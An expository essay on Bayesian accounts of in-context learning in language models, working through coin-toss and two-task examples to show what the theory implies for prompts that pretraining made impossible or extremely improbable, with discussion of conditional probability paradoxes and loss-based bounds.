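# What Bayesian accounts of in-context learning say about prompts that pretraining made improbable or impossible

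## In-context learning as inference about a hidden task

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Its developers set its weights during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In-context learning happens afterwards, with the weights fixed, when the model gets better at a task because its prompt contains examples of that task. The term became common through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 on "few-shot" prompts, typically of 10 to 100 worked examples.

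*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a very short prompt of this kind. Its three lines are "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't name the task, and "a physicist" would be just as grammatical an ending, so only the two finished lines indicate that the task is to give a nationality. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from scratch from such examples or recognizes one from training.

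Bayesian accounts describe in-context learning as recognition of a task. They treat the pretraining data as text produced by many different tasks, with no labels showing which task produced which text. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the task from the words so far, and it makes the same inference from the examples in a prompt. The account gives exact numerical predictions for prompts that resemble the training data. Its implications are less obvious for prompts that the training data almost never contained, or could not have contained, and they depend on what pretraining rewards.

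### The mixture and the posterior predictive

The account assumes that each training sequence x arises in two stages. A task θ comes from a distribution π over tasks, the prior, and the sequence then comes from that task's own distribution, p(x | θ). Averaging over the tasks gives the pretraining distribution:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) π(dθ)

With a finite number of tasks, the integral becomes a sum of the probability of x under each task, weighted by that task's prior probability. "Task" is meant broadly here. In a plain-language post for the Stanford AI Lab, a "news topics" task covers the words in news stories, how articles are written, and how a story relates to its topic.

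Now take the first few tokens of a sequence, a prefix s, and ask what token y comes next. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which favours the tasks that made s likely:

π(dθ | s) = p(s | θ) π(dθ) / p(s)

Each task has its own prediction for y. The average of these predictions, weighted by the posterior, is the posterior predictive:

p(y | s) = ∫ p(y | s, θ) π(dθ | s)

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that a mixture adapts to the preceding tokens, even though it looks like a fixed blend of its components. Each new token changes the weights on the components but not the components themselves. This reweighting is the Bayesian counterpart of in-context learning.

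### Why training aims at the posterior predictive

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that draws a task, draws a sequence from it, adjusts the network's weights to reduce its prediction error on that sequence, and repeats. The Bayesian result comes from the way the procedure measures error, since no step computes a posterior or identifies the task for the network.

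The measure is log loss. If a model q gives probability q(y | s) to the token that actually follows, its penalty is −log q(y | s), which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Write p(s) for the probability that a training sequence begins with the prefix s. The expected loss over a whole sequence is then

L(q) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_y p(y | s) [−log q(y | s)]

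where the outer sum runs over all prefixes and the inner sum over all next tokens. Adding and subtracting log p(y | s) inside the brackets splits this into two parts:

L(q) = Σ_s p(s) H(s) + Σ_s p(s) KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) )

Here H(s) is the entropy of the next token, the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor that knows p perfectly. It does not involve q, so the first sum is a constant that no amount of training can reduce. The second sum contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

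KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with Q when the outcomes follow P. It is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. The second sum is therefore the model's excess loss, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals the posterior predictive after every prefix that p can produce.

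Ortega and colleagues gave this argument for sequence prediction in general. The argument does not require log loss. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives a similar split of squared error into the gap between the model and the Bayes predictor, and the Bayes predictor's own error.

Every KL term in the sum is weighted by p(s), the probability of the prefix s under the pretraining distribution. Prompts that users might type later get no separate weight. A bad prediction after s raises the loss substantially if p(s) is large, but barely changes it if p(s) is tiny. If p(s) is zero, the prediction has no effect on the loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) build on this point in *Position*, arguing that two models with zero or near-zero KL divergence between them, and so equivalent test loss, can still behave in markedly different ways.

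A network reaches the minimum only if it is flexible enough to represent the posterior predictive and training has enough data and finds the best weights. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, stress that these conditions fail in practice, so any trained transformer only approximates the posterior predictive, even on data like its training data.

### A worked example with two coins

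*A Research Question*, an online note about what such models do on unfamiliar data, proposes a training distribution small enough to work out by hand. There are two coins, one that lands heads with probability 1/3 and another that lands heads with probability 2/3. Suppose each training sequence is made by choosing one coin with equal probability and tossing it repeatedly. The tasks are the two coins, and the prior is 1/2 on each.

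Let the prompt be heads, heads, tails. The 2/3 coin produces it with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, and the 1/3 coin with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27. Since the prior is equal, the posterior follows the ratio of these numbers: 2/3 for the 2/3 coin and 1/3 for the other. The posterior predictive for another head is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 0.56.

Each further head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin, and each tail halves them. After eight tosses with six heads, the odds are 16 to 1 and the predicted probability of heads is about 0.65, close to the 2/3 that someone who knew the coin would give. Ortega and colleagues use a bound on extra log loss to show how fast Bayesian prediction converges. On any sequence, the total extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the task is at most the logarithm of one over that task's prior probability. For two equally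 likely coins, not knowing the coin therefore adds at most log 2, or one bit, however long the sequence.

A network can arrive at 5/9 without doing this sort of calculation explicitly. Among training sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, two in three come from the 2/3 coin, so the next toss is heads in five cases out of nine. The network only has to match that frequency. A model that predicted 2/3 after these three tosses, as if the coin were certain, would have a KL divergence of about 0.027 nats there (nats are the units of log loss with natural logarithms). Because one training sequence in nine begins this way, this adds about 0.003 nats to the expected loss, and training with enough data can remove an error of that size.

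Experiments on similar problems support this. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on binary sequences whose probability of a one was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then gave it a 32-token prompt containing five ones, had it continue the sequence many times, and recorded the proportion of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of these proportions estimates the posterior implied by the model's predictions, and it closely matched the exact posterior. With an empty prompt, the same procedure recovered the uniform prior. This test is more demanding than comparing next-token predictions, since different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. However, it used data from the training distribution and a small, fully known set of tasks. Nobody can write down the pretraining distribution of the largest language models, and Genewein and colleagues list limited data, imperfect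 optimization and off-distribution inputs among the reasons the Bayesian description may fail for those models.

### Two versions of the account

Xie and colleagues developed the version for language models. Their tasks are "concepts" that each govern a whole document. Each concept is a hidden Markov model (a chain of unseen states that emit the visible tokens), and a language model has to infer it to continue the document coherently. They assume that the language model fits p exactly, so they can study p instead, and they prove that under certain conditions the right concept can be inferred even from prompts whose format is improbable under p.

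In the other version, the experimenter chooses the prior. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) sample artificial datasets from such a prior and train a transformer to predict held-out labels from the remaining examples. They call this design the prior-data fitted network. On Gaussian processes, a family of random functions whose posterior has an exact formula, the network's predictions were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones.

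The mathematics is the same in both versions, but the second is easier to test on unfamiliar prompts. An experimenter who wrote the prior can determine whether a prompt had positive probability and, when feasible, calculate the posterior predictive. For a model trained on web text, the prior is a theoretical construct, and the claim that a prompt lies outside it is a conjecture about data nobody has fully surveyed.

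### Three ways for a prompt to be unfamiliar

"Out of distribution" is a common label for any prompt unlike the training data, but it covers situations where the account has quite different implications. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) treat these situations separately in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, and the two coins provide an example of each. Every case raises the questions of whether the posterior predictive exists and whether training makes the model match it.

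A **zero-probability prompt** is one that no task in the prior could have produced. Suppose the alphabet has a third symbol for a coin that lands on its edge, and the prompt is heads, tails, edge. Neither coin ever lands on its edge, so p(s) = 0 and the formula for the posterior divides zero by zero. Bayes' rule may then give no answer, in which case training has no target to match and the loss is the same whatever the model predicts. Müller and colleagues likewise prove a match only for inputs with positive probability density under the prior.

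A **negligible-probability prompt** is possible, but so much rarer than typical prompts of its length that the loss hardly depends on the model's response to it. One example is a sequence of 600 tosses with exactly 300 heads. Both coins are equally likely to have produced it, so the posterior predictive for heads is exactly 1/2. But such sequences together make up only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the 600-toss sequences in the training distribution. A model that predicted heads with probability 2/3 after every one of them would add less than 10⁻¹⁸ nats to its expected loss. The posterior predictive therefore exists, but training may not bring the model anywhere near it.

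A prompt belongs in this class if it is much less probable than typical prompts of the same length. Length alone is not enough, because any particular sequence of 600 tosses is improbable, even a typical one. A particular sequence with 300 heads belongs because a typical sequence, with 400 heads, is about 2⁹⁹ times as probable.

A prompt comes from a **task outside the prior** when the process that generated it is not among the tasks in the training data. A fair coin matches neither of the two coins in the training data, but it can easily produce heads, heads, tails, which is an ordinary prompt under p. The posterior predictive exists, and training pushes the model towards 5/9 as before, but the correct probability for a fair coin is 1/2. Statisticians call Bayesian inference misspecified when the true process is not among its hypotheses, and the question is then how accurate its predictions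 are.

The same prompt can fall under two headings, because a task outside the prior concerns the prompt's source, while the other two terms concern its probability. A fair coin, for example, is a task outside the prior. If it is tossed 600 times, it will usually give close to 300 heads, so its long sequences have negligible probability, although its short ones do not. *A Research Question* points out that a prompt's probability under the training distribution shrinks as the prompt grows, until the training data no longer determine how the model should continue it. A coin that can land on its edge is also a task outside the prior, and its prompts have probability zero once the coin has landed on its edge.

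## Prompts of probability zero: why Bayes' rule gives no answer

On the Bayesian account, the correct prediction after a prompt s is a ratio of two probabilities under the pretraining distribution:

p(y | s) = p(sy) / p(s)

Here sy is the prompt s followed by the token y. Every sequence that begins with sy also begins with s, so p(sy) is never larger than p(s). When p(s) is zero, p(sy) is zero for every y, and the ratio p(sy)/p(s) becomes 0/0. We can avoid the division by writing the formula as x · p(s) = p(sy), where x is the predicted probability of y, but when both p(s) and p(sy) are zero, every x satisfies this equation, so Bayes' rule is consistent with any prediction.

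In the coin example, the prompt "heads, tails, edge" has probability zero under both coins, so Bayes' rule supplies no weights for averaging their predictions. Each coin's own prediction is also undefined, because a task, on this account, is only a distribution over sequences, and neither coin's distribution includes a sequence with an edge. Because tosses are independent, one could keep the usual predictions of 1/3 and 2/3, which would put the answer between those numbers, but this assumes that a coin behaves as usual after landing on its edge.

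A milder problem arises when a prompt is impossible under some tasks but not all. If we add a third coin that always lands heads, and the prompt is 99 heads followed by one tail, the other two coins can still produce the prompt, so the posterior exists. But the always-heads coin has a posterior probability of zero, and no number of further heads can raise it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for language models: if a prompt has zero probability under the task that its examples illustrate, Bayesian inference can't identify that task. They rule this out by assuming that, under that task, every hidden state can come first and can follow any other state, and that for each token there is a state that can emit it. Every string can then be produced by at least one path of hidden states, so it has positive probability.

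Under this assumption, the proof's condition for successful inference requires each example to provide more evidence about the task than certain error terms, which come from the prompt's unnatural format. One of these terms is log(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the probability of any starting state. It is 6.9 nats if c is one in a thousand and 13.8 nats if c is one in a million, and it grows without limit as c approaches zero. The theorem therefore covers improbable prompts, although it requires more evidence per example as c shrinks, but it doesn't cover impossible ones.

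### Different predictions, same loss

The expected loss weights each prediction by the probability of its prompt, so predictions after impossible prompts don't affect it. Suppose that after the prompt "heads, tails, edge", one model predicts heads with probability 1/2 and another predicts edges forever. If they agree everywhere else, they have the same expected loss. More data can't distinguish them either, because sequences from the pretraining distribution never begin with that prompt, and so both models give the same likelihood to every training set.

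Any longer prompt that begins with heads, tails, edge also has probability zero, so the loss doesn't constrain how a model continues the sequence from there. Three symbols give 59,049 possible prompts of length ten, and only the 1,024 without an edge have positive probability. The loss doesn't constrain what a model predicts after the other 58,025.

Reizinger and colleagues call this functional non-identifiability. They note that the data distribution is guaranteed to determine all of a model's next-token predictions only if every finite prefix has positive probability. They also trained small transformers on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, and found that networks with the same test loss can complete impossible prompts very differently. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns from possible prompts affects its response to impossible ones. Bayes' rule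 doesn't determine this effect, which depends on the network and how it was trained.

*TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on generating tabular data, puts the account in a common way, describing a sequence model trained by maximum likelihood as approximating the posterior predictive "at its optimum". But the optimal prediction is unique only for prompts with positive probability, since every prediction is equally optimal when the prompt is impossible.

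### Continuous data and the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Prior-data fitted networks make nearly exact Bayesian predictions from prompts containing real-valued data, even though Bayes' rule seems to give no answer for any such prompt. If a prompt contains a number drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, for example, the probability of drawing exactly that number is zero, whichever number it is.

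The explanation lies in Kolmogorov's general theory of conditional probability, which Taraldsen (2019), in *Conditional probability in Rényi spaces*, traces to 1933. The theory doesn't define the probability of an outcome Y given a single value x. It asks for a whole function g(x) at once, and requires that for every (measurable) set B of values

∫_B g(x) P(dx) = P(Y occurs and x lies in B)

At least one such function always exists. But if g satisfies the equation, so does any function that differs from g only on a set of values with total probability zero, because the integrals don't change. Mathematicians call these functions versions of the conditional probability. So for a continuous distribution, the probabilities alone don't determine the prediction after any particular prompt.

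Continuity removes most of this ambiguity. If two continuous versions differed at x, one would be larger than the other throughout some small region around x. If that region had positive probability, the two integrals over it would differ, so one of the functions would fail the requirement. There is therefore at most one continuous version wherever prompts have positive density. The usual networks are continuous functions of their numerical inputs. The argument fails outside the support. If all training inputs lie between 0 and 1, a small region around an input of 2 has probability zero, and a continuous network can predict anything there without affecting its loss.

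The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox shows that a probability conditional on a zero-probability event can depend on which family of events it is treated as belonging to, even when the event and the underlying distribution stay the same. Suppose a point is chosen uniformly at random on a sphere, and we want the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator, given that it lies on a particular circle through the two poles. One approach replaces the circle with a thin band of constant width and lets the width shrink to zero. The point is then equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, and since a third of the circle lies within 30 degrees of the equator, the answer is 1/3. Another approach treats the circle as a pair of opposite meridians and replaces each with a thin wedge between neighbouring meridians. The wedges are widest at the equator and narrow to nothing at the poles, so more of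 their area is near the equator, and the answer in the limit is 1/2.

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, discusses a similar case, in which a random point on the Earth is known to lie on the equator. He takes it as obvious that the probability of its lying in the western hemisphere is 1/2. But he also points out that strips around the equator that are "fat in the west, thin in the east" can shrink to it and give a higher value. Anyone who wants to get 1/2 from a limit has to justify excluding such strips without assuming that the answer is 1/2.

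### Adding a little noise

Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the geometry of the sphere has no direct counterpart in them. Taking a limit is still the most natural way to define a posterior for a prompt of probability zero. Real data contain errors, so one can assume that every task occasionally produces them, calculate the posterior, and then let the error rates go to zero. But the result depends on how the error rates shrink, just as the result on the sphere depended on the shape of the strips.

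Suppose task A emits only the letter a, task B emits only b, and each has a prior probability of 1/2. The prompt is "ab", which neither task can produce. Now let task A emit a b by mistake with probability ε at each position, and let task B emit an a by mistake with probability kε, where k is a fixed positive number. The two likelihoods are

p(ab | A) = (1 − ε) ε

p(ab | B) = kε (1 − kε)

The priors are equal and cancel, and so does one factor of ε. The posterior for task A is

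π(A | ab) = (1 − ε) / [(1 − ε) + k(1 − kε)]

which tends to 1/(1 + k) as ε goes to zero. The predicted probability that the next letter is an a has the same limit. With k = 1 it is 1/2, with k = 9 it is 1/10, and with k = 1/9 it is 9/10. To obtain any desired value r between 0 and 1, set k = (1 − r)/r. If k keeps changing as ε shrinks, there may be no limit at all.

The original distribution gives no reason to prefer one value of k, because the noisy distribution approaches it as ε goes to zero whatever k is. When ε is one in a million and k = 9, the noise changes the probability of any event over two-letter sequences by at most about one in 100,000. Yet the answer after "ab" is close to 1/10, and it would be close to 9/10 if the two error rates were swapped.

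Some prompts are less sensitive. The prompt "aab" contains one mistake under task A and two under task B, so the posterior for A tends to 1 for any fixed k. This agreement with majority voting depends on the two error rates shrinking at comparable speeds, as the table shows.

| Error rate of task A | Error rate of task B | Limit of posterior for A after "ab" | Limit of posterior for A after "aab" |
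|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| ε | 9ε | 1/10 | 1 |
| 9ε | ε | 9/10 | 1 |
| ε² | ε | 0 | 1/2 |
| ε³ | ε | 0 | 0 |

Symmetry is one way to choose a posterior. Swapping the letters and the tasks together leaves the noiseless distribution unchanged, and so does reordering the letters in a sequence. If beliefs after impossible prompts must respect both symmetries, the posterior after "ab" has to be 1/2. This principle is reasonable, but it isn't part of Bayes' rule, and it no longer determines the posterior if the priors are unequal, say 0.6 and 0.4.

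Adding noise to the training data has a more practical use. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks, identical except for their random seeds, to assign the input 0 to class 0 and the input 1 to class 1, with no other training inputs. All of them learned this, but their outputs differed for inputs between 0 and 1. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the outputs in that range much more predictable.

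The noise gave those intermediate inputs positive density, so the networks had a posterior to learn, but it also determined that posterior. With equal noise on both classes, an input of 0.6 favours class 1 by about 22,000 to 1. Doubling the standard deviation for class 0 alone would have made the same input favour class 0 by about 17 to 1. Training on noisy data gives the model a definite target, but that target is the posterior under a new pretraining distribution.

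### Other repairs and what they add

Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* explains that the ratio formula is usually treated as the definition of conditional probability, but that some philosophers take conditional probability as basic and regard the ratio as, at best, a formula that agrees with it. Hájek defends this second position with cases where a conditional probability seems clear although the ratio is undefined. For example, someone who learns that a die landed odd gives probability zero to its having landed even, but the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is surely 1.

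Such examples are convincing but help little with prediction. Given the prompt "ab", the first letter was certainly an a, but logic doesn't determine the next letter. In Hájek's less trivial examples, the value comes from symmetry or independence.

Karl Popper, who held that universal laws have probability zero in an infinite universe, devised axioms under which conditional probabilities exist for every condition, even a contradiction. Miller (2018) works out the smallest model of these axioms, which contains only a necessary truth and a contradiction. Given the contradiction, both have probability 1. A predictor that followed this pattern after an impossible prompt would give every next token probability 1, which is useless as a forecast. But the prompt "ab" is not a contradiction, and Popper's axioms also allow an ordinary probability distribution after it, though they don't determine which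 one.

The axioms of probability do require predictions to be consistent with each other. Suppose we set the posterior for task A after "ab" to 0.3, and assume that each task keeps emitting its usual letter. Then the next letter is "a" with probability 0.3, and seeing it raises the posterior for task A to 1. That 1 follows from the 0.3 by Bayes' rule, but the axioms don't determine the 0.3.

Alfréd Rényi also made conditional probability basic, in a theory published in 1955. According to Taraldsen, he did so because he needed to include unbounded measures, such as a uniform distribution over all whole numbers. The total of such a measure is infinite, so no whole number has an ordinary probability, but given that the number is between 1 and 10, each of the ten has probability 1/10. For events of probability zero, one can picture a theory of this kind as a ranked list of distributions, starting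 with the pretraining distribution. If the first gives a prompt probability zero, the second is used; if that also gives zero, the third is used, and so on. This is a coherent way to represent beliefs about impossible prompts, but somebody still has to specify the second distribution, and the pretraining data contain no information about it.

**Cromwell's rule** is meant to prevent the problem by giving zero prior probability only to what is logically impossible. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Hájek calls the same demand "regularity" and objects that ordinary learning breaks it, since anyone who becomes certain of some evidence gives probability zero to its negation. He also proves that no real-valued probability can satisfy it across uncountably many mutually exclusive possibilities. For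 each whole number n, at most n of them can have a probability of 1/n or more. Every possibility with positive probability falls into one of these finite groups, so only countably many can have positive probability.

This second objection doesn't apply to text, because the finite strings over a finite vocabulary are countable. One can follow the rule by mixing the original distribution p with a catch-all distribution u that gives every string positive probability:

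p′(s) = (1 − δ) p(s) + δ u(s)

Mixing in the catch-all u with δ = 0.01 adds at most about 0.01 nats to the expected loss on a whole sequence from p. But after a prompt with p(s) = 0, the prediction is δ u(sy) / (δ u(s)) = u(y | s), which depends on neither the pretraining distribution nor δ. After "ab", for example, a and b are equally likely to come next if u draws letters uniformly, but a is more likely if u favours repeating patterns. Cromwell's rule only requires u's probabilities to be positive. Universal priors, which cover every computable pattern, are an ambitious attempt to choose u on principle.

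Game theorists met a version of this problem when they asked what a player should believe after an opponent makes a move that has probability zero in equilibrium. David Kreps and Robert Wilson answered it in 1982 with the concept of sequential equilibrium. They suppose that every player makes every available move with at least a tiny probability, if only by mistake, so that Bayes' rule gives beliefs after any move. They then make the mistakes ever rarer, so that play approaches the proposed equilibrium, and take the limit of the beliefs. Beliefs count as consistent if at least one such sequence of mistakes leads to them. A sequential equilibrium also requires each player's strategy to be a best response given those beliefs.

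This is the same calculation as the noise calculation for "ab", but Kreps and Wilson use the free choice differently. Suppose that in a simple signalling game, a player of unknown type sends a message that no type was supposed to send. Any belief about the sender's type can then be justified by some pattern of mistakes. Kreps and Wilson allow all of these beliefs and use the players' incentives to narrow down the possible outcomes. Later refinements, such as the intuitive criterion of In-Koo Cho and Kreps, rule out some beliefs based on which types could have gained from the unexpected message. The letters in "ab" weren't chosen for gain, so this extra information isn't available for tasks A and B.

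### The softmax objection

One could object that language models never face an undefined conditional. A language model normally ends in a softmax, a function that converts a score z_y for each token into a probability:

q(y | s) = exp(z_y) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has positive probability after every prompt. The probability of a whole string is the product of its token probabilities, so no prompt has probability zero under the model's own distribution q.

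The objection is right about q. As Reizinger and colleagues put it, the model still has a completion distribution after an impossible prompt, even though the data's is undefined. The Bayesian account, however, makes a claim about how q relates to p. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, describes the trained network as approximating the answers that Bayes' rule would give if prompts came from the pretraining data. After "ab", Bayes' rule gives no answer, so the model's distribution, though valid, can't be called accurate or inaccurate relative to p.

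The model's own distribution q can't serve as the standard for judging its predictions. The ratio q(sy)/q(s) always exists, but q(s) is the product of the model's next-token predictions, so the ratio equals the prediction q(y | s) for every language model, including one with random weights.

One can also explain any answer after the fact by choosing suitable error rates. If a model predicts an a after "ab" with probability 0.7, an exact Bayesian would do the same on the assumption that errors are 3/7 as common in task B as in task A. If the model's probability were 0.2, the Bayesian would match it by assuming that errors are four times as common in task B. A Bayesian account of in-context learning that can be adjusted to fit every result doesn't predict any of them. To make a testable claim, its defender has to state the error rates in advance and justify them independently of the model's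 answer.

### Does real text contain impossible prompts?

For models trained on real text, the answer depends on whether "the pretraining distribution" means the corpus or the idealized source behind it.

If the pretraining distribution means the corpus itself, nearly every prompt has probability zero. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens can contain at most about 10¹³ of them. Even an ordinary sentence, if newly written, would usually have probability zero. The Bayesian account would then barely apply to the prompts that people actually use, and the model with the lowest possible loss would be one that memorized the corpus. The account therefore concerns an idealized distribution from which the corpus is a sample.

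No finite amount of data can establish that a prompt has probability zero under that distribution. If none of a billion independent training sequences begins with the prompt, its probability could still be as high as about three in a billion, at the 95 percent confidence level. There is also reason to doubt that many prompts have probability exactly zero, because web text includes typing errors, random passwords and pages of machine-generated characters. If even one source can produce any string of characters, every string has positive probability. Reizinger and colleagues therefore regard tiny positive probabilities as the more realistic case.

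Software can still give some prompts a probability of exactly zero. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually divides a given text in only one way. If it always encodes a common word as a single token, the same word split into two shorter tokens never appears in the training data, although the model can take it as input. A developer may also reserve tokens that no pretraining document uses. People who type ordinary text into a chatbot rarely create such prompts, because their words go through the same tokenizer, but a researcher can easily create them by feeding tokens directly to the model.

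The probability of most strange prompts is therefore better described as extremely small than as zero. If documents of type A contain stray b's, and documents of type B stray a's, the ratio k in the noise calculation is a fact about the data, even if it is hard to measure, and the posterior after "ab" has a definite value. Müller and colleagues point out that a network has no apparent way to distinguish a likelihood of zero from one very close to it, since its training data typically contains no examples of either. Its answer may be just as arbitrary in both cases, but it can be wrong only for the improbable prompt, which has a correct posterior.

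## Prompts of negligible probability: what the training loss leaves open

An improbable prompt, unlike an impossible one, has a correct Bayesian answer. But real training stops a little short of the minimum loss, so the model's answer can differ from the Bayesian one. The smaller the prompt's share of the training distribution, the larger that difference can be.

### A bound for a single prompt

Let ε be the model's excess loss over a whole sequence, which, as shown earlier, is a sum over prefixes:

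ε = Σ_s p(s) KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) )

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Dividing the term for one prefix s by p(s) gives

KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) ) ≤ ε / p(s)

Suppose that the excess loss ε is 0.01 nats and that one training sequence in a billion begins with s. This excess loss is very small, at 0.00001 nats per token over a sequence of 1,000 tokens. Yet the divergence after s can be bounded only by 0.01 / 10⁻⁹, or ten million nats. A model that ignores the prompt and gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a divergence of at most log 50,000, about 10.8 nats, so the bound doesn't exclude it. The bound begins to exclude uniform guessing only for prompts that open about one training sequence in 1,080.

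A better bound for an individual prompt requires an assumption about the model beyond its loss. A model could match the posterior predictive after every prefix except s. All of its excess loss would then come from s, and its divergence there would be exactly ε/p(s).

### Typical prompts are improbable too

This argument seems to prove too much, because it also applies to ordinary training sequences. If the training data are fair coin tosses, each sequence of 100 tosses has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the bound for each is about 10²⁸ nats. Yet a model with low loss must predict well after most of these sequences.

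Low probability is therefore the wrong test. If we draw prompts of 100 tosses from p, their average divergence is part of the sum that makes up ε, so it is at most 0.01 nats. At most one in a hundred of these prompts can then have a divergence above 1 nat, though the loss doesn't determine which ones.

The same reasoning works for any set A of prompts of equal length. If their total probability is p(A), their average divergence is at most ε/p(A). All sequences of 100 fair tosses together have probability 1, so the bound for them is ε. The 600-toss sequences with exactly 300 heads have a total probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ under the two biased coins, so the bound for them is about 7 × 10¹⁴ nats. *A Research Question* claims that training leaves long prompts undetermined. This is right for balanced sequences like these, whose total probability falls as they get longer, but not for long prompts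 in general.

More generally, suppose that a user's prompts come from a distribution Q, and that no prompt is more than C times as probable under Q as under p. Then

Σ_s Q(s) KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) ) ≤ C Σ_s p(s) KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) ) ≤ Cε

If the prompts come from the pretraining distribution, C is 1. If Q always produces the same prompt s, C is 1/p(s), which gives the single-prompt bound again. If Q can produce a prompt that has probability zero under the pretraining distribution, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

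For prompts from a rare task, C has a limit that doesn't depend on their length. If a task has a prior probability of 1/1,000, p includes its distribution with that weight, so C is at most 1,000. With ε = 0.01 this allows an average divergence of 10 nats, which is a weak guarantee, but reducing ε a thousandfold would lower the bound to 0.01 nats. By contrast, for a fair coin and a model trained on the two biased coins, C grows by about 6 percent with every toss, reaching about 360 after 100 tosses and about 2 × 10¹⁵ after 600.

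*What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) proves a result of this kind for transformers. It assumes that no prompt is more than κ times as probable in use as in pretraining, so κ plays the role of C. It then compares the model with a predictor that knows the task. Averaged over T examples, the model's extra log loss is at most of the order of

β/T + κ b Δ

Here β is an upper limit on the logarithm of one over the task's prior probability, Δ is the model's average error on pretraining prefixes, and b is another constant. The first term comes from having to infer the task and shrinks as examples accumulate. The second comes from imperfect pretraining. The paper treats κ as fixed, but for prompts made of separate examples, κ may grow with every example.

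### Improbable joins

The least probable parts of a few-shot prompt are usually the transitions between examples. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with short biographies, which typically go from a person's name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A prompt about nationalities instead goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which is an improbable step even though each example could appear in an ordinary biography.

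Suppose each join is 100 times less probable in training text than in the prompts, whatever the task. A prompt with n joins is then 100ⁿ times less probable in training than in use, so C is at least 100ⁿ. With ten joins, C is at least 10²⁰, and an excess loss of 0.01 nats guarantees only that the average divergence is below 10¹⁸ nats. To guarantee an average divergence below 0.01 nats, the excess loss would have to be 10⁻²² nats. Each further example adds evidence about the task, but it also weakens the guarantee that the model uses this evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

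The factor of 100 is only an illustration. Web text includes quizzes, glossaries and lists of solved exercises, where similar joins are normal, so the factor for a real prompt has to be measured.

### How Bayes' rule copes with joins

Exact Bayesian inference is much less sensitive to joins than the Cε bound implies. If a join is equally improbable under every task, it multiplies every likelihood by the same factor, which cancels out of the posterior. A join does harm only when it is less probable under the right task than under a wrong one, because it then counts as evidence against the right task.

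Xie and colleagues make assumptions that limit this harm. In their model, a delimiter such as a newline separates the examples, and certain hidden states emit only the delimiter. From any hidden state, the probability of moving to one of these delimiter states is above c₁ under the right task and below c₂ under every other task. The probability of starting a document in a given delimiter state is between c₃ and c₄. The starts of the prompt's examples must also resemble what follows a delimiter in training documents, and how closely depends on how much more probable the best answer is than the runner-up. Finally, the prior must include the right task.

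These bounds give the error terms that, as mentioned earlier, each example has to outweigh. Xie and colleagues call the right task θ* *distinguishable* if, for every other task θ,

Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > log(1/c) + 2 log(c₂/c₁) + log(c₄/c₃)

The left side sums the average evidence against θ from each token of one example. The right side is the most evidence that the joins could give in favour of θ. It equals log(1/c) plus two terms for the delimiters, where c is again the lowest probability of any starting state.

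Suppose that c₁ is 0.05, c₂ is 0.1, c₃ and c are 0.01, and c₄ is 0.02. The right side is then about 4.6 + 1.4 + 0.7 = 6.7 nats. A ten-token example has to provide 0.67 nats of evidence per token, and a three-token example 2.2. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text per join.

If the condition holds, each example on average reduces the odds of each wrong task by at least some fixed factor, so these odds shrink exponentially. Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows without limit, the most probable answer under the posterior predictive becomes the most probable answer under the right task. Wrong tasks that are too similar to the right one for the condition to hold also tend to give similar answers. For such cases, Xie and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the extra error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

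The theorem applies to a language model only if the model fits p exactly, and more recent work often makes the same assumption. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) assumes an arbitrarily powerful model, trained to the optimum, and concludes that it learns the Bayes-optimal predictor. The assumption matters because an exact fit makes ε zero, and therefore Cε zero for any finite C, whereas with any positive ε, enough joins make the Cε bound useless.

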